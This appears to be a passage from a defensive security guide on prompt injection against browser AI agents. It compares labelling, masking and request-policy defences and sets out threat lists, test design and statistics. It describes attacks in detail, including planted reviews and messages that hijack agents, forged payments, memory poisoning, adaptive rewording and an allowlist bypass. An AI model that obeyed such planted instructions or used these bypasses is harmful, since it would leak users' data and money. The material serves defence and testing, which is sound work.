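Another weakness is that an attacker may still be able to change the data the plan uses. Willison later quoted an example from the paper on CaMeL, Google DeepMind's more elaborate version of the pattern. An assistant has to send a document to a client, and the quarantined model extracts the document's name and the client's email address from a file. An attacker who can edit the file can't add a step to the plan, but they may be able to change the address and receive the document.

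### Hiding the untrusted parts of a page

Web pages are hard to fit into this pattern because the agent has to see a page to know what to click, and the page mixes the site's own buttons with text from strangers. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes UCM, a system that replaces the untrusted parts with placeholders such as "user comment" and leaves the rest of the page visible.

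The agent can ask a quarantined model about a hidden part, but it must specify the type of answer in advance. The answer can be true or false, a number, a date, or one of a list of options, none of which can contain a planted instruction.

On ten test websites, agents completed about as many of the 100 tasks with UCM as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. On GitLab, a site for software projects, agents with UCM could not do tasks that needed free text, such as describing a feature a user had requested. The researchers fixed this by letting the quarantined model return text if the user approved it first.

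An attacker can still make the quarantined model give a wrong answer of the right type. Suppose the agent looks for the issue marked as critical by asking the quarantined model a yes-or-no question about each one. An attacker can write an issue that makes the model answer "yes", and the agent then works on the attacker's issue.

### How SOPGuard checks the destination

Wang and colleagues leave untrusted text visible to the agent and check where data is going. They built SOPGuard into BrowserOS, and it works in four steps:

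1. **Label.** When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text in a database together with the page's origin.
2. **Propagate.** When the agent produces something new, such as a summary, SOPGuard records which stored items it came from. The new text receives the origins of all those items.
3. **Compare.** Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's origins with the page's own origin.
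4. **Ask the user.** If any origin differs, SOPGuard pauses and shows a pop-up that names the origins and offers two buttons, Approve and Deny.

If J is the set of stored items that went into new text d, the propagation rule is

O(d) = ⋃ O(j), for all j in J.

J is hard to find. Including everything the agent has read would be safe but would cause a warning on nearly every site after the first. SOPGuard instead asks the agent's own model which items it used. With GPT-5.4 and o3, the average overlap between the predicted and correct origins was at least 0.955, where 1 is a perfect match. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini was less accurate.

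This makes part of the check depend on a model that has read the attacker's text. Wang and colleagues tested planted text that tried to corrupt the labels as well as steal the data. The violation rate rose only slightly, even when an automated attacker kept rewording the text. They acknowledge that a stronger attack may be possible.

In the main tests on SOPBench, SOPGuard reduced the violation rate to 0.00, both with and without an attacker. Tasks took 2.07 to 5.79 percent longer, and the researchers found no significant change in how many the agent completed. Approved transfers don't count as violations, so a rate of 0.00 means SOPGuard caught the transfers before they happened. The rate doesn't measure whether a real user would click Deny.

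SOPGuard doesn't have to recognise an attack, which is a large advantage over detectors that look for planted instructions. Wang and colleagues tested five such detectors. WebSentinel missed at most 1 percent of hostile pages but flagged 6 to 44 percent of clean ones, depending on the site. BrowseSafe missed 41 to 64 percent of hostile pages.

### The labels in SPIDES

SPIDES, which Zverev and colleagues published in October 2026, both hides text and checks where data goes. Egor Zverev also worked on UCM.

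SPIDES gives each element of a page two labels. The integrity label, I, is Trusted if the site's operator can vouch for the content and Untrusted otherwise. The reader label, R, is the set of parties allowed to see the content, which can include the user and any number of web origins. Content that everyone may see is labelled Public.

The user keeps a list of sites whose operators they trust, and those operators add the labels to their pages' HTML. On a trusted forum, for example, the menus would be Trusted and the posts Untrusted. SPIDES treats everything on other sites as Untrusted and Public, even if those sites supply their own labels.

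The software around the model also keeps a context label, which covers everything the agent has seen so far. It starts as Trusted and Public. SPIDES replaces an element with a variable if showing it would make the context label stricter:

hide if (I(context) = Trusted and I(element) = Untrusted) or R(context) ⊈ R(element).

The second condition hides private data until the context has the same readers or fewer.

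The agent can have a quarantined model process a hidden variable, in which case the result is another hidden variable. It can also inspect the variable and see the text. Inspecting Untrusted text makes the context Untrusted. Inspecting private text limits the context to readers who are allowed to see both:

R(context) becomes R(context) ∩ R(text).

The context label never becomes less strict. An agent that has read a hostile email can't regain a Trusted context by moving to another page, because the email is still in its history.

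### Two rules for browser actions

SPIDES applies one or both of two rules before the agent acts. An action's "arguments" are the details the agent supplies with it, such as the text to type, and they include any hidden variables.

**Trusted Action:** I(context) = Trusted and I(arguments) = Trusted.

**Permitted Flow:** target origin ∈ R(context) ∩ R(arguments).

Trusted Action means no untrusted text has influenced the action. Permitted Flow means the site receiving the data is allowed to see it. If an action doesn't meet the rule required for it, SPIDES asks the user for approval.

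| Browser action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Reading a page, switching tabs, viewing logs | None |
| Clicking, navigating, pressing keys or submitting on a trusted site | Trusted Action |
| The same actions on any other site | Either rule |
| Typing without submitting, or choosing from a list, on any site | Either rule |
| Running a script | Always blocked |

The rules are stricter on trusted sites because the user has accounts there. Zverev and colleagues assume that users may be logged in to any trusted site and have no accounts elsewhere. A click on a trusted site could therefore make a payment or delete a file, and SPIDES can't determine in advance what a button does.

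When an action has to satisfy only one of the two rules, an agent with a Trusted context can send private data to any site. It can then copy the user's address from one account into a booking form elsewhere, as the user might well ask. But SPIDES doesn't prevent every leak. In the *AgentTell* tests, agents revealed private facts through their choice of which link to click. If both sites were on the trusted list and the agent had read only their operators' text, the click would satisfy Trusted Action and go through.

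Zverev and colleagues trust the model as long as no untrusted text has reached it, so a model with hostile aims of its own could also make a payment without asking while its context is labelled Trusted.

### A shop page with a hostile review

Zverev and colleagues illustrate the labels with a shop page for £79 earbuds. The product name and price are Trusted and Public. A review containing a planted instruction to email an outside address is Untrusted. The page also shows part of the user's saved card number, which is Trusted but readable only by the user and the shop.

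At first, the agent sees the product and the price, with variables in place of the review and the card number. The table shows how the two rules apply as the agent reads more of the page, assuming that the shop is on the trusted list and the other site is not.

| What the agent has read | Context label | Click "Buy" | Type the card number in the shop's form | Type it on another site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
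| Product and price | Trusted, Public | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Also the card number | Trusted, {user, shop} | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Also the review | Untrusted, {user, shop} | Asks the user | Allowed | Asks the user |

In the first two rows, Trusted Action holds, so the agent can buy the earbuds without interrupting the user. Once the agent has read the review, that rule fails for every later action. The agent can still type the card number into the shop's form because the shop is a permitted reader, but it needs approval to submit the form. It also needs approval to open the user's webmail to send the email, if the webmail site is on the trusted list.

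The user might have asked the agent to buy the earbuds only if the reviews were good. A quarantined model could read the reviews, but its answer would be another hidden variable. The agent has to inspect that answer before acting on it, and the purchase then needs approval. UCM would give the agent a plain "true" or "false" and let it proceed with the purchase, so a hostile review that changed the answer could cause the agent to buy the earbuds.

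### The MicroNet test

To compare these defences, Zverev and colleagues built MicroNet, a closed set of 28 linked websites with 470 pages. It includes a shop, a social network and a search engine. The researchers themselves labelled the elements on the 16 trusted sites. They wrote 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which require data to move between sites, and 56 attacks. Half of the attacks try to leak private data, and half try to trigger an action under the user's account.

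They ran everything five times with each of five models, two from OpenAI (the Sol and Terra versions of GPT-5.6) and three from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5). The test assumed that an attacker controls the output of any model that has read untrusted text. To simulate this in 50 of the attacks, the test software replaced the main model's response with the actions the attacker wanted when the planted instruction reached that model, so the model's training to resist such instructions could not help.

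The other six attacks planted false data that the agent needed for its task. The researchers couldn't predict which questions the agent would ask about that data, so they let the models respond normally. Those six results are less of a worst case than the other 50.

Each range below runs from the lowest model average to the highest. The ranges for no defence, and the completion rates for SOPGuard and UCM, combine the published results for different kinds of attack and task.

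| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed | Approvals per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5–95.7% | 58.2–91.1% | None |
| SOPGuard | 53.2–73.2% | 58.2–93.2% | 0.22 |
| UCM | 4.6–6.8% | 42.9–67.5% | None |
| SPIDES | 0% | 67.1–86.1% | 1.84 |

UCM stopped all 50 instruction attacks, but the six false-data attacks succeeded in 43.3 to 63.3 percent of runs. An extended version, UCM+, let the quarantined model write free text but hid its answers from the main model. UCM+ blocked every attack but completed fewer tasks than SPIDES on every model, partly because the agent could never read a hidden value, even when a decision depended on it.

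With three of the five models, SPIDES completed fewer tasks than an undefended agent. But with Claude Opus 5.5, it completed 67.1 percent of tasks, compared with 58.2 percent for the undefended agent. Anthropic's safety classifiers had blocked some undefended runs because the agent could see login details or phishing messages. SPIDES avoided some of these blocks by hiding that content from the main model.

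Hiding and inspecting text also costs money. Zverev and colleagues estimate that a task costs $0.37 to $1.42 with SPIDES and $0.17 to $0.66 without a defence.

The 0 percent result is convincing evidence that the software enforces its rules, because even a completely hijacked model couldn't get around them. But the same researchers designed the rules, wrote the attacks and supplied the labels, and on real websites some labels will be missing or wrong.

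### Why SOPGuard's two results differ

SOPGuard checks only whether the agent writes one site's data into another site, and it scored perfectly on SOPBench because that benchmark tests the same thing. Only 17 of MicroNet's 56 attacks are meant to leak private data between sites. Another 11 are meant to leak data within one site, and the other 28 are meant to trigger an action.

In one MicroNet attack, a hostile private message on a social network tells the agent to copy the user's recovery email address into the user's public profile. The address and the profile belong to the same origin, so SOPGuard did not prompt for approval. The attack succeeded in all 25 runs.

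SPIDES stopped the same attack at the last step every time. It let the agent type the address into the profile form because the social network was a permitted reader. But the message had made the context Untrusted, so the click on "Save changes" needed approval, and the simulated user refused.

SOPGuard also doesn't check most of the actions an attacker might want. It compares origins only when the agent enters text, so it doesn't check a click that deletes a project.

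These gaps don't explain all the successful attacks. With Claude Sonnet 5, an average of 41 attacks succeeded against SOPGuard, so even if all 39 attacks outside SOPBench's scope worked, at least two leaks between sites must have got through as well. The adversary may be part of the reason, since SOPBench's attacker has to persuade a real model, while MicroNet's attacker chooses the agent's actions.

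An analyst could reasonably use SOPGuard against leaks between sites, but its 0.00 result is no evidence that it protects against forged payments or leaks within one site.

### Is the same-origin policy the right goal?

Trail of Bits recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents. Its version needs neither labels from site operators nor a model's judgement. The browser keeps a list of the origins of all pages and files in the chat:

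- If the list is empty, the agent can send requests anywhere.
- If there is one origin on the list, the agent can send requests only to that origin.
- If there are two or more, the agent can't send any requests, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model.

This rule would stop an agent from copying email to a forum. It would also stop the agent from paying an emailed invoice, because the agent couldn't send anything after reading both the mailbox and the bank's site.

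The proposed rule would not stop theft within a single site, which Trail of Bits itself demonstrated. The researchers sent a hostile direct message on Instagram that led the agent to collect the names of the user's contacts or parts of their messages. With a tool for using the page, the agent could send them out through Instagram's own chat. The rule would allow that if Instagram were the only origin on the list.

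Roesner and Kohlbrenner call the same-origin policy essential to browser security, but they accept that an agent may need to see several sites to do what the user wants. SOPGuard allows data to move between sites once the user has approved the transfer.

Zverev and colleagues argue that restoring the policy is not sufficient, because a site can contain both private and public areas, as in the recovery-email attack. They also consider it unnecessary, because many transfers between sites are harmless. In one MicroNet task, the agent checks a discount on a speaker by taking the product's name to another site and looking it up there. SOPGuard requested approval in all 25 runs. SPIDES requested it in four, and never merely because the data had crossed from one site to another.

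Zverev and colleagues have the better argument about the goal. A change of origin is only a rough sign of what matters to the user: who gets the data and who influenced the action. But the browser already tracks the origin of every page, whereas SPIDES requires labels that operators have not yet added. For a site without labels, an origin check is probably the best default available.

SPIDES also relies partly on origins, because its reader labels consist of the user and a set of origins. These labels can't specify that one person on a social network may read a message and another may not. Zverev and colleagues acknowledge that this could allow some leaks within a site.

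### ceLLMate checks requests instead of sources

ceLLMate doesn't track where data came from at all. It checks what the agent's action does at the receiving site. A click is hard to judge, because the same position on the screen might open an email or delete it. The request that the browser then sends to the site is usually much clearer.

Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *CELLMATE*, therefore want site owners to publish an "agent sitemap", which matches requests to named actions such as viewing a cart or placing an order. The owners or another trusted party also write policies for these actions. One policy might allow orders up to a certain price. ceLLMate then works in three steps:

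1. A language model selects the sites and policies that the task needs. It sees the user's request but no web content.
2. The user reviews the selection and can change it.
3. A browser extension blocks every request that the selected policies don't allow.

The three models tested chose the right policies for at least 94 percent of tasks in each category. They were less reliable with details such as price limits. On 32 shopping tasks, they got both the policies and the details right 81 to 97 percent of the time.

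To imitate a completely hijacked agent, Meng and colleagues scripted 12 attacks on GitLab, including deleting a project and giving the attacker access to one. The user's task only required reading and writing issues. All 12 attacks used forbidden actions, and ceLLMate blocked every one. This shows that the enforcement works, but it doesn't estimate how many real attacks would need a forbidden action. Pages took 7.25 percent longer to load with 100 entries in the sitemap and 15 percent longer with 300.

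Limits on what an agent may do don't stop an attack that uses only permitted actions. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay a €240 invoice, and a hostile email supplies the attacker's account number. A policy that allows one payment of up to €240 would allow this one. SPIDES would ask the user first, provided the webmail site labels the email as Untrusted.

ceLLMate has the advantage when the agent itself is hostile, because its policies apply whatever the agent's reasons are. An agent with permission only to read forum posts couldn't use the bank, even if no untrusted text had influenced it. The two defences could work together. In its current form as an extension, though, ceLLMate assumes that no other extension interferes with the browser's requests. The sample session's shopping extension would need checking for that before anyone relied on ceLLMate there.

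### Who supplies the labels

SPIDES depends on operators to label their pages correctly, because it treats unlabelled content on a trusted site as Trusted and Public. If the forum's owner added a comment box and forgot to label it, the agent would read strangers' comments as the forum's own text. If a bank forgot to label an account balance, the agent could send it to any site. Leaving a site off the trusted list also leaves its private data unprotected, because SPIDES then treats all of the site's content as public.

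Marking only the untrusted parts is fairly easy. Nikolić and colleagues needed 15 to 30 rules per site for GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit. Labelling who may see each piece of data is harder because often only the operator knows. Zverev and colleagues compare the work to adding accessibility information, which many sites already do.

A language model can also guess which parts of a page are untrusted. Nikolić and colleagues gave a model the structure of each page with all the text removed, so that it couldn't follow instructions planted there. It found every group of untrusted elements on Reddit but missed about 7 percent of them on Booking.com and 10 percent on GitLab. This would save an operator some work, but an attacker could still post instructions in any group the model missed.

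Any script that can rewrite a page can also rewrite its labels. Zverev and colleagues leave such attacks to other defences. In the sample session, the shopping extension can run scripts on every site, so it could label a hostile forum post as Trusted.

SPIDES also assumes that typing has no lasting effect until the agent submits something, but many webmail services save drafts automatically. An assistant that had read a hostile forum post could therefore leave text in a draft without triggering the check on clicks. Another agent might then mistake the draft for the user's own writing, unless the webmail site labelled drafts as Untrusted.

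### Who approves the exceptions

The MicroNet results assume an ideal user. This simulated user approved every request in the runs without attacks and, in the runs with attacks, refused every request that the attacker had influenced. For the six false-data attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol decided whether the attacker had influenced a request.

SPIDES thus responds to many attacks by asking the user for approval, so its 0 percent result depends on the user answering correctly. A real user who wrongly approved one in ten of these requests would let those attacks through.

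SPIDES also prompts the user for approval about eight times as often as SOPGuard. A user who completed 20 tasks a day would see about 37 requests from SPIDES and four from SOPGuard, so prompt fatigue is a greater concern with SPIDES. The comparison is a little unfair to SPIDES, since SOPGuard's lower count is partly due to missing most of the attacks. Zverev and colleagues also made the other defences request approval whenever necessary to match SPIDES's protection. With a limit of eight approvals, SPIDES then completed more tasks than SOPGuard or UCM on every model.

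Labels could also make the question more useful. If the account number in a payment is still in a hidden variable, its label marks it as untrusted, so the software could point it out to the user.

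## Write the list of threats and test the defences

A list of threats combines the inventory, the tool entries and the site pairs in a form that someone can act on. Each threat in the list includes one way the session could go wrong, the control that should prevent it, and a test of that control.

### Eight fields for each entry

Published threat lists often only describe the attack. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik, 2025) lists a description, impact, severity and example for each threat, but not whose login the agent would use or how to check a defence. A single severity rating can also be ambiguous. In one example, a hostile page plants a note in an agent's memory, and the agent later fills in weak passwords on banking sites. Mudryi and colleagues rate this threat "Low", which could mean that the harm is small or that the attack is unlikely.

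The format below has separate fields for these points. The last column gives the entry for a forged payment in the sample session.

| Field | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Who controls the text or command that starts the attack? | Anyone with a forum account |
| Entry point | Where does it reach the agent? | A forum post |
| Agent | Which agent reads it? | The shopping agent |
| Authority | Whose rights does the agent use? | The user's, through the open bank login |
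| Target | Which site or tool does it affect? | The bank's payment form |
| Harm | What does the user lose? | Money, perhaps permanently |
| Control | What should prevent it? | A separate browser profile for the shopping extension, with no bank login |
| Test | What would show that the control works? | The agent in that profile tries to open the bank's account page and reaches only a login form |

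The authority field matters because a confused-deputy attack depends on the agent having rights that the attacker lacks. If the user logs out of the bank, the payment in this example fails, whatever the forum post contains. The control field should record whether the agent cannot take the action, asks the user first or declines, because each needs a different test.

### Ten entries for the sample session

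The entries are in order of priority.

| Threat | Input and entry point | Agent and authority | Target and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Forged payment | Anyone with a forum account, through a post | Shopping agent, with the user's bank login | Bank: the attacker receives money |
| 2. Wrong account number | Anyone who can email the user, through a false invoice | Assistant, with the user's bank login | Bank: the user's payment goes to the attacker |
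| 3. Instruction passed on in a draft | Anyone with a forum account, through a post that the assistant saves | Shopping agent, with the user's bank login | Bank: the attacker receives money |
| 4. Theft through the mailbox | Anyone who can email the user, through a message | Assistant, with the user's mail login | Webmail: the attacker receives private mail or login codes |
| 5. Hostile shopping agent | Its maker, or someone who has tampered with it; no web page needed | Shopping agent, with every login in the profile | Bank and webmail: theft and forged actions |
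| 6. Extension commands the assistant | Whoever controls the shopping extension, through the assistant maker's website | Assistant, with all its rights | Webmail, and perhaps local files |
| 7. False fact in memory | The owner of any page the assistant summarises | Assistant; it needs no login, because the user acts on its answer | The user calls a fraudster's number, believing it is the bank's |
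| 8. Mail copied to the forum | Anyone with a forum account, through a post | Assistant, with the mail and forum logins | Forum: private mail becomes public |
| 9. Disclosure by mistake | Nobody; the user sets an ordinary task | Assistant, with the mail and forum logins | Forum: a search or reply reveals a private detail |
| 10. Hostile page tool | A company whose script runs on the forum, through the tool list | Assistant, with the forum login and anything in its conversation | Forum tools: the company receives data from the task |

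Each threat needs at least one control and a test for it:

| Threat | Control | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Forged payment | Separate profile with no bank login | Tell the agent in that profile to open the bank's account page |
| 2. Wrong account number | Payment prompt that shows the account number and its source | Email a test invoice with a changed number and read the prompt |
| 3. Instruction passed on in a draft | Separate profile and separate mail account | Have the assistant save a post as a draft, then look for the draft from the shopping agent's profile |
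| 4. Theft through the mailbox | Browser prompt that shows the whole message and its recipient | Email a request for test data from a second account, then check that account's inbox |
| 5. Hostile shopping agent | Separate profile with no bank or mail login | Run a script that tries forbidden actions with the extension's permissions |
| 6. Extension commands the assistant | No other extension with access to the assistant maker's website | Check that site's permissions, then try to start a harmless task there from a test extension |
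| 7. False fact in memory | Stored memory and use of past chats both switched off | Put a false phone number on a test page, then ask for the number in new conversations |
| 8. Mail copied to the forum | New conversation after each mailbox task | Plant a request for test data in a thread, then search the replies and the server log |
| 9. Disclosure by mistake | New conversation after each mailbox task | Repeat the mail-to-forum test with no planted text |
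| 10. Hostile page tool | Limit on the data each tool can receive | Add a tool to a test site and record everything it receives |

Moving the shopping extension to its own profile helps with four of the ten threats: the forged payment, the draft, the hostile agent and the commands to the assistant. Defending against the draft threat also requires a separate mail account. If each threat had its own document, an analyst might miss that one change helps with all four.

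The memory test needs repeating for each product, because the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab found that the success of attacks that plant text in memory files depends on the system, the model and the attacker's goal.

### Rank by harm, reversibility and access

The ranking puts severe, lasting harm first. Among threats with similar harm, those open to the most attackers come first.

| Threats | Harm | Can the user undo it? | Who could cause it |
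|---|---|---|---|
| Forged payment, wrong account number, instruction in a draft | Loss of money | Often not | Anyone with a forum account or the user's email address |
| Theft through the mailbox | Loss of private mail, and of accounts that send login codes there | Only partly, by changing passwords | Anyone with the user's email address |
| Hostile shopping agent, extension that commands the assistant | Loss of money, mail or files | Often not | Whoever controls the installed software |
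| False fact in memory | Loss of money if the user acts on it | Yes, until the user acts | The owner of a page the assistant summarises |
| Mail copied to the forum, disclosure by mistake | Depends on the detail | Only partly, because others may have copied it | Anyone with a forum account, or nobody |
| Hostile page tool | Loss of data from one task | No | A company with a script on the site |

The order is a judgement, and another user might reasonably change it. For a doctor whose mailbox contains patients' letters, a leak to the forum could be worse than a forged payment.

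Many risk registers multiply harm by probability, but for these threats the probability would usually be a guess. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that this guess could be far off. The study tested prompt injections, most of which had appeared on real websites, on 1,024 tasks. The original text worked against GPT-5.5 in 0.49 percent of tasks, but an automated attacker that could revise the text, with up to 64 attempts per task, succeeded in 65.23 percent.

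If a successful attack costs the user €2,000, the expected loss per task is about €10 at the first rate and about €1,300 at the second. The same threat could come near the bottom or the top of the list, depending on how hard the analyst thinks an attacker will try. That is harder to establish than who can post on a forum or whether a bank can recall a transfer.

*Building Browser Agents* (2025) also argues for ranking threats by harm first. It notes that detection-based defences usually make an attack less likely to succeed but don't eliminate that type of attack, and it calls even minimal failure rates unacceptable for email and banking. This is a good reason not to move a forged payment down the list because a vendor reports a low injection rate. Taken literally, though, the paper's standard would rule out most agents for these tasks, since no model is perfect.

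Measured rates are still useful for comparing two versions of an agent under the same attack.

### Use marker data in test accounts

A marker is a harmless piece of invented text that shows where an agent has been reading, like the animals on Roesner and Kohlbrenner's test pages. To test for leaks, a tester could put one invented booking reference in the mailbox and a different one on the bank page. Any reference that leaked would show which site it came from.

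A tester should search for parts of the marker and reworded versions as well as the exact text, which was all that SOPBench counted.

The tests should use accounts and websites that the tester controls. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used local copies of websites, invented logins and harmless files. They judged each attack from web addresses, the agent's actions and server logs. These records are better evidence than the agent's own account, which may leave out a leak.

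Banks rarely offer customers a test account, so payment tests need a mock bank page. Testers also need to check whether the agent can open the real bank's public home page, because a product that blocks banking sites may not recognise the mock page as a bank.

Chen and colleagues defined success before trying each attack and reset the test environment before each attempt. Without a reset, text from one run could influence the next. A memory test has to keep stored text between sessions of the same run and clear it before the next run.

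### Cover different pairs of sites and stages of an attack

A team can vary the attacks on the sample session's nine pairs of sites by following MicroNet, a test set that Zverev and colleagues built. Its attacker can own a site, post on one or control a frame, and can try to leak data or trigger an action. The harm can occur on the site where the attack starts or on another. MicroNet has at least two attacks for each of the 12 combinations (3 × 2 × 2). A small team could start with one attack per combination and add more where the harm would be greatest.

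It also helps to record how far each attack gets. Zhang and colleagues distinguish between an agent reaching the attacker's page, interacting with it, and completing the attacker's goal. In one test, a detector called SnapGuard stopped every interaction with the attacker's page, but 24.3 percent of all attacks still succeeded. The successful attacks were downloads that started with a single click and didn't need an attacker's page. SnapGuard would have scored perfectly on a test that counted only interactions with the page.

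### Let the attacker adapt

A test with fixed attack text shows only whether a defence stops that text. Zhang and colleagues gave an automated attacker a description of each defence and let it try up to ten versions of a hostile pop-up. SnapGuard, one of these defences, had held the original pop-ups to a 15.9 percent success rate against an agent that reads both screenshots and page structure. The automated attacker raised the rate to 80.6 percent. SnapGuard had blocked most of the original pop-ups because the screenshots looked too plain, and the attacker could change the page's appearance.

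Attacks on this type of agent succeeded 92 percent of the time on average across 11 defences. The agent, which used a small open model, already fell for 89.3 percent of the original pop-ups with no defence, so the attacker's adaptation explains little of that average. SnapGuard shows the effect of adaptation more clearly because it worked well until the attacker adapted.

An adaptive attack rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. In the *BrowseSafe++* test, repeating the original text 64 times could also have raised the success rate. If each attempt is independent and succeeds 0.49 percent of the time on average, 64 attempts would produce at least one success in at most 1 − 0.9951⁶⁴ of the tasks, or about 27 percent. The measured rate was 65.23 percent, so rewording the text probably raised it beyond what repetition alone would achieve.

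A tester can have a language model rewrite the planted text after each failure, up to a limit set in advance. The tester then needs to run the best version again, because a version that succeeded once out of ten may have done so by chance. Zhang and colleagues ran each selected page three more times.

The test should also include clean pages. When Zhang and colleagues trained a detector on their own attack pages, it stopped every attack but also flagged 76.7 percent of harmless pop-ups for one type of agent and 38.9 percent for the other. Chen and colleagues pair each hostile page with a copy that lacks only the injection, so a detector can't score well just by recognising a type of website.

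Testing the detector alone isn't enough either. Chen and colleagues asked models to identify injections and, separately, to do tasks on the same pages. In 74.15 percent of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had identified it in the identification test.

### Test what happens once the model is misled

Tests should measure separately how often an attacker can mislead the model and what a misled agent can do. An agent that is rarely misled can still do a lot of damage when it is. To test what a misled agent can do, the MicroNet software replaced the misled model's actions with the attacker's.

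Someone testing a commercial product usually can't replace the model's output, but can type the attacker's request as the user. For example, a tester could ask the shopping agent to open a mock bank page and fill in a payment. If the agent complies, only the model's judgement about who is asking protects the user from the same request in a forum post. If it refuses, the tester still records "declines". To justify "cannot", the tester can run a script with the agent's permissions and check that the browser blocks it.

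Software rules also need tests with unusual input. Browser Use, an open-source agent, let users limit it to a list of approved domains. Mudryi and colleagues found that the check could mistake a user name embedded in a web address for the site's host name. An attacker could put an approved domain there and send the agent to an unapproved site. A test with ordinary addresses would not have found this flaw, CVE-2025-47241, which the researchers rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity.

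If the control is an approval prompt, the test should include real people. MicroNet's simulated user never made a mistake, but a real user could face about 37 SPIDES prompts a day. A more realistic test would mix a few attack prompts into a normal day's work and count how many of them the person approves.

### How many runs are enough

The second model in *WebMCP-Phalanx* stopped all 80 attacks through tool descriptions, but the true success rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p, the probability of 80 failures in a row is (1 − p)⁸⁰. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence:

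p = 1 − 0.05^(1/80) ≈ 0.037, or 3.7 percent.

| Runs with no successful attack | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 80 | 3.7% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same answer once there are 20 or more runs. Showing that a rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 runs, which is rarely practical by hand. This difficulty is another reason to prefer a control that works even when the model is misled.

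Small samples with some successes are just as uncertain. If two of three attacks succeed, the 95 percent interval has a lower and an upper limit. At the lower limit, the probability of two or more successes is 2.5 percent:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.09.

At the upper limit, the probability of two or fewer successes is 2.5 percent:

1 − p³ = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.99.

The true rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 99 percent. Three runs are enough to show that an attack is possible, but too few to show which of two browsers is safer.

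These calculations assume independent runs of similar attacks. Testing one planted comment 80 times is weak evidence of how a defence handles a different comment, and no number of fixed attacks tests it against an attacker who adapts. The attacker who adapted to *WebMCP-Phalanx* succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts, far above the 3.7 percent limit.

### Compare with a run that has no attack

A defence can also stop an agent from finishing ordinary tasks. To measure that cost, it may seem natural to attack the agent with and without the defence and compare how many tasks it completes, but the attack itself can change that number. Lee and colleagues found this in *WebMCP-Phalanx*:

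| Condition | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Attack, no defence | 66 of 80 |
| No attack, no defence | 61 of 80 |
| Attack, second model checks the text | 56 of 80 |

With the defence, the agent completed five fewer tasks than in the run without an attack, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.48). The gap is ten tasks when compared with the first row, where the agent completed extra tasks under attack. The researchers trace those extra completions to an online checkout, where the hostile tool's name fitted the task and led the agent through more of the steps.

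An attack can also lower task completion, which fell from 100 to 95 percent in the two-page test. A defence that stops such an attack could seem to improve the agent's ability when it has only removed a distraction.

Lee and colleagues therefore recommend using a run without an attack as the baseline. A fourth condition, with the defence but no attack, shows how much the defence itself lowers performance, separately from any remaining effect of the attack. Each condition should use the same tasks, so that harder tasks in one condition are not mistaken for a drop in performance caused by the defence. Wang and colleagues used a paired test of this kind for SOPGuard.

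### When to review the list

Browser agents can change without the user installing anything new. Gemini, for example, gained auto browse during the Washington tests. ChatGPT Atlas without Agent Mode sometimes included text from frames in early trials but consistently left it out in the main tests. Roesner and Kohlbrenner suspect a model guardrail caused this change. If so, the protection could also disappear without notice.

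| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| New agent, or a new ability in an existing one | Its inventory entry and every pair of sites it can reach |
| New extension, or a new permission | Which agents it could command and which prompts it could click |
| New or changed page tool | Its description, its hints and the data it receives |
| New browser version | Every "cannot" entry |
| New model, including a fallback model | Every "declines" entry |
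| New login in the session | Every pair that includes that site |
| Memory switched on | Every threat that a new conversation was supposed to stop |
| Published attack on one of the products | The matching entry, or a new one |

Browsers update too often for a full review after each update. The "cannot" tests are quick, because one successful attack disproves the entry, so a tester could run them every time. The slower tests of the model's judgement can wait until there is a new model or the agent's abilities change.

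Mudryi and colleagues recommend adding every successful attack to a regression suite, a set of tests that developers rerun after each change. The suite should also include variations of each attack, since LayerX got around Anthropic's May fix with a variation.
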